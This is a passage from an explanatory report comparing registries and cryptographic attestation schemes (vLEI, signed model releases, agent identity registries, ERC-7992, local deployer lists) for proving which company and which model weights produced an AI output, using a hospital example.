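Entries can also go out of date. Holders are supposed to renew every year, when the issuer rechecks the details, but the overall renewal rate was 57.1%. It was 89.8% in Japan and 50.8% across countries outside the EU. A hospital should therefore check when an entry was last verified before relying on it, particularly if company A has recently changed hands. The records do help with takeovers, since 99% of registrants have reported information about their parent companies.

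These figures count LEIs, and the vLEI is at an earlier stage. GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework* (2026) reached version 4.0 in March. NordLEI's *Global vLEI requalified as QVI under new identity* describes the only issuer in a 2024–2025 European Banking Authority pilot, which requalified after changing its name. Another issuer, TrustAsia, plans to explore using the vLEI in signed PDFs and in C2PA credentials, which record where a media file came from, according to Asset Servicing Times' *GLEIF qualifies TrustAsia as vLEI Issuer*. For AI agents, a prototype called Agent-Anchor lets a customer check during a call that a voice agent belongs to the company it claims to represent.

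Kech (2026), in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, describes that prototype and argues that companies should set up the organisational link first. Kech says that methods for identifying models aren't yet in production and that even good ones wouldn't show who is accountable. Kech is GLEIF's chief executive, so this order of priorities suits GLEIF, but the point about accountability is correct. The hospital still needs the link to the model, because it can use a vLEI to find out whom to sue over the summary but not to check whether M wrote it.

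#### Companies that vouch for themselves

Company A could also publish everything itself. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes three levels of key. A root key lasts for years and signs a key for each model family. The family key signs records of the weights and of each deployment, and a short-lived deployment key signs the outputs. The company publishes its keys and any revocation notices on its own website. A separate signed record can link an 8-bit copy to the original weights, which would suit B.

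The arrangement works if the hospital already knows company A's website. Otherwise, an impostor can publish a set of keys that looks just as valid. Old keys are also a problem, because Sharif recommends removing a replaced key from the public list after 30 days and keeping it in the company's archive. A hospital that needs the key in 2036 therefore depends on the archive surviving. The draft was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

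The draft *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), which was due to expire in August, has separate fields for a model's hash and the owner's identity. It recommends that owners name their models within their own namespace, perhaps based on a domain name, so that no central body is needed. But domains lapse, and whoever buys a company's old domain could name models under it.

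#### Official registers

Some government lists link AI products to companies. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of systems intended for certain high-risk uses, in which providers enter their name, their address and the system's trade name. China's internet regulator publishes lists of generative AI services and the companies that filed them. Neither scheme requires a public hash of the model's weights. The hospital could use these lists to confirm that company A offers a product called M, but it would still have to trust A to say which file is M.

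### Registries without company names

Some registries deliberately leave out the company. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an internet draft from October, proposes permanent identifiers for AI agents and robots. One operator would run the central database, and competing registrars would enrol the agents, much as companies compete to sell web addresses. Each identifier, such as id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg, has twenty random consonants so that it doesn't spell a word somebody might pay for.

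At the two strongest of five levels, each new identity requires its own physical security chip or token that a recognised manufacturer has certified, so creating thousands of false agents is expensive. The central record must not contain the operator's contact details, which stay with the registrar if it collects them. A relying party needs a separate credential to find out which company is responsible.

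Nobody in the system, including the registry's operator, may revoke or reassign an identity. Drake wants to prevent an administrator from switching an agent off, though relying parties can still stop trusting it. If a chip is stolen, whoever holds it can sign as the agent, and the owner can disable it only with a second chip that is already enrolled. These rules don't accept proof of ownership as grounds for reassignment, so the registry couldn't return the identity to company A even if a court ruled in the company's favour.

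If a complaint about a readable name succeeds, the registry permanently retires the name instead of reassigning it, which is unusual. A squatter then has nothing to sell, but a company whose name an impostor registered first could never use that name in the registry, even after getting rid of the impostor.

Drake acknowledges that the central database can't detect a dishonest registrar that invents evidence of a chip. A registrar could also enrol a real chip to the wrong party, and because enrolments are permanent, the rightful holder could never use it at that level. Drake's company runs a registrar and a draft version of the central registry. The governing authority that would oversee them doesn't exist yet.

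ERC-7992, the draft Ethereum standard, registers models instead of agents. Anyone can submit a commitment to a model, and the contract returns an identifier and records the submitter's blockchain address as the owner. Only that address can update the entry or mark the model as deprecated. The draft doesn't require checking which company controls the address or whether that company has any right to the model, so B could register its cheap substitute there.

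The draft describes the commitments as immutable but also gives owners a function for replacing them, so it advises users to record the exact commitment along with the identifier. Once a model is deprecated, the contract must refuse to verify its proofs, including old ones. If company A deprecated M in 2028, the hospital could no longer use the contract to check the proof for a summary from 2026. An optional extension can store results at the time of verification. The sample code isn't ready for use because its proof check is a placeholder that accepts every proof.

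A third approach is for each relying party to keep its own list. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) assumes such a list of deployers, the companies that host agents. When one deployer's agent passes work to another's, both deployers sign a record of the handover. A thief who steals one deployer's key still can't forge a request from another, because the other deployer's signature would be missing. In a test across three Amazon data-centre zones, their program accepted all 1,000 valid records, taking about 5 milliseconds each.

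Liu and Yu take the list as given. They warn that if deployers could enrol themselves, nobody could tell false deployers from legitimate ones. A user can remove a key from the local list, but the prototype has no way to replace keys safely or to notify other users of a revocation.

| Design | Who runs it | What it links | How it can fail | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates with public logs | Many authorities and several logs | A key to a domain name | An authority certifies the wrong key and nobody reads the log | In use across the web |
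| Signed model releases | The model owner | A hash to the signer | An impostor signs under a similar name | Tools exist for model files; Sharif's draft, which adds outputs, was due to expire in October 2026 |
| vLEI | GLEIF and its qualified issuers | A key to a legal entity and its officers | The company's details are out of date, or an issuer makes a mistake | Issuers operating; prototypes for AI agents |
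| Agent Identity Registry System | One operator and competing registrars | A permanent identifier to a key, often in a chip | A registrar invents the evidence | Individual draft with the author's own implementation |
| ERC-7992 | A smart contract | A model commitment to a blockchain address | The address belongs to an impostor or a thief | Draft with placeholder code |
| Local list of deployers | Each relying party | A key to a deployer | Somebody admits the wrong deployer | Research prototype |

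### An authenticated agent can run any model

Several of these designs identify agents or the companies that host them. An agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks, often by calling other programs. *AI Identity* (2026) bases a model's identity on its weights, architecture and origin, which stay the same until somebody retrains it. An agent's identity comes from its system prompt, tools and credentials, and may last only for one task. Attackers can rewrite the prompt or steal the credentials without touching the model. B, by contrast, is tempted to keep the agent's name, prompt and credentials but switch to a cheaper model.

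Coslett drew this distinction in *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity* and tested it for a further note by swapping the model behind a live service in three ways. The ordinary controls, such as signed credentials, file manifests and API keys, still passed, but Coslett's structural fingerprint detected each swap in about six seconds.

Three swaps are far too few to estimate how often the fingerprint would miss one. The finding that the ordinary controls fail is more convincing, because it follows from how they work. A credential authenticates whoever holds the key, and the key stays the same when the weights change.

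A good reputation can make the problem worse. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that an operator can register a valid identifier, earn trust with a good model and then secretly swap in a different one. One earlier scheme includes a hash of the model in the agent's record, but only an outside issuer vouches for the hash, and nothing compares it with the running model. Anyone who compromised the issuer could make it approve a substitute model.

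If the hospital can't inspect B's machine, it can watch how the agent behaves. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) does this for coding agents that run on a developer's computer but use a model hosted elsewhere. It compares the agent's actions with those of known models under the same conditions. Its verdicts are evidence about behaviour and don't prove which weights were used. A verdict of "unknown" means the actions don't match any registered model well enough, and leaves open which model produced them.

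A stronger remedy is to make the agent's credential depend on the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers announce material changes, such as fine-tuning, and that such changes trigger a new attestation. It also asks cloud platforms to tie credentials to a trusted environment so that a stolen credential won't work elsewhere. The hospital's receipt already meets the main requirement, because the key that signs it never leaves the TEE and the signed contents include H(*W*). An agent's registry entry could point to such receipts but can't replace them.

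### One registry or many?

For a hospital with one supplier, the best registry may be the contract. Company A can print *K*_A in an appendix, and a lawyer can check who signed. This becomes impractical as the numbers of hospitals and developers grow. If 1,000 hospitals each deal with 50 developers, they need 50,000 separate key exchanges. With a shared registry, each party registers or connects once, for a total of 1,050 registrations and connections.

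A central registry also avoids conflicting records and provides one place to announce a revocation. Drake argues that it keeps identities scarce too, because if two independent registries each allowed one identity per chip, every chip could have two. But a central registry is also a single target for thieves and governments, and its mistakes affect everyone. Drake proposes keeping safe copies of the data and having a procedure for replacing the operator, which would help more after a failure than during one.

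With several registries, no single body can exclude a developer, and a mistake in one may show up as a disagreement with another. When registries disagree, the hospital has to decide which to believe. It also has to be able to read them all, and their formats are already diverging. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes that companies increasingly issue their own agent identifiers, each in its own format. In April, NIST was still asking for comments on how to identify and authorise agents.

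Li and Xia think organisations can agree on common rules for evidence and disputes without sharing a central service. That seems right for names. Two registries can use the same format without sharing a database, and having both independently confirm company A's key is better than relying on one, provided the hospital requires them to agree. Keeping identities scarce is different, because only a common index can show that a chip already has an identity.

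Public registration reduces privacy. Rivals can't recover M's weights from a hash, but they can infer from the date of a new entry that company A is about to release something, and from an entry for an 8-bit copy that a customer may want to run M cheaply. Drake acknowledges that a permanent identifier makes an agent easy to track and may expose the people behind it. Keeping the operator's details with the registrar protects those people, but then the patient who sues over a discharge summary has to persuade the registrar, or a judge, to release the name.

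Entry requirements can also keep people out. Each vLEI issuer sets its own fees, and an individual who releases a model under a pseudonym may have no legal entity to register. Enrolment in Drake's system is free, but the higher levels require a chip from an approved manufacturer. A registry could exclude fewer people by accepting unverified entries and labelling them clearly. The hospital would refuse a model with that label, but a student who wanted to experiment with it could still check that the author had signed the file.
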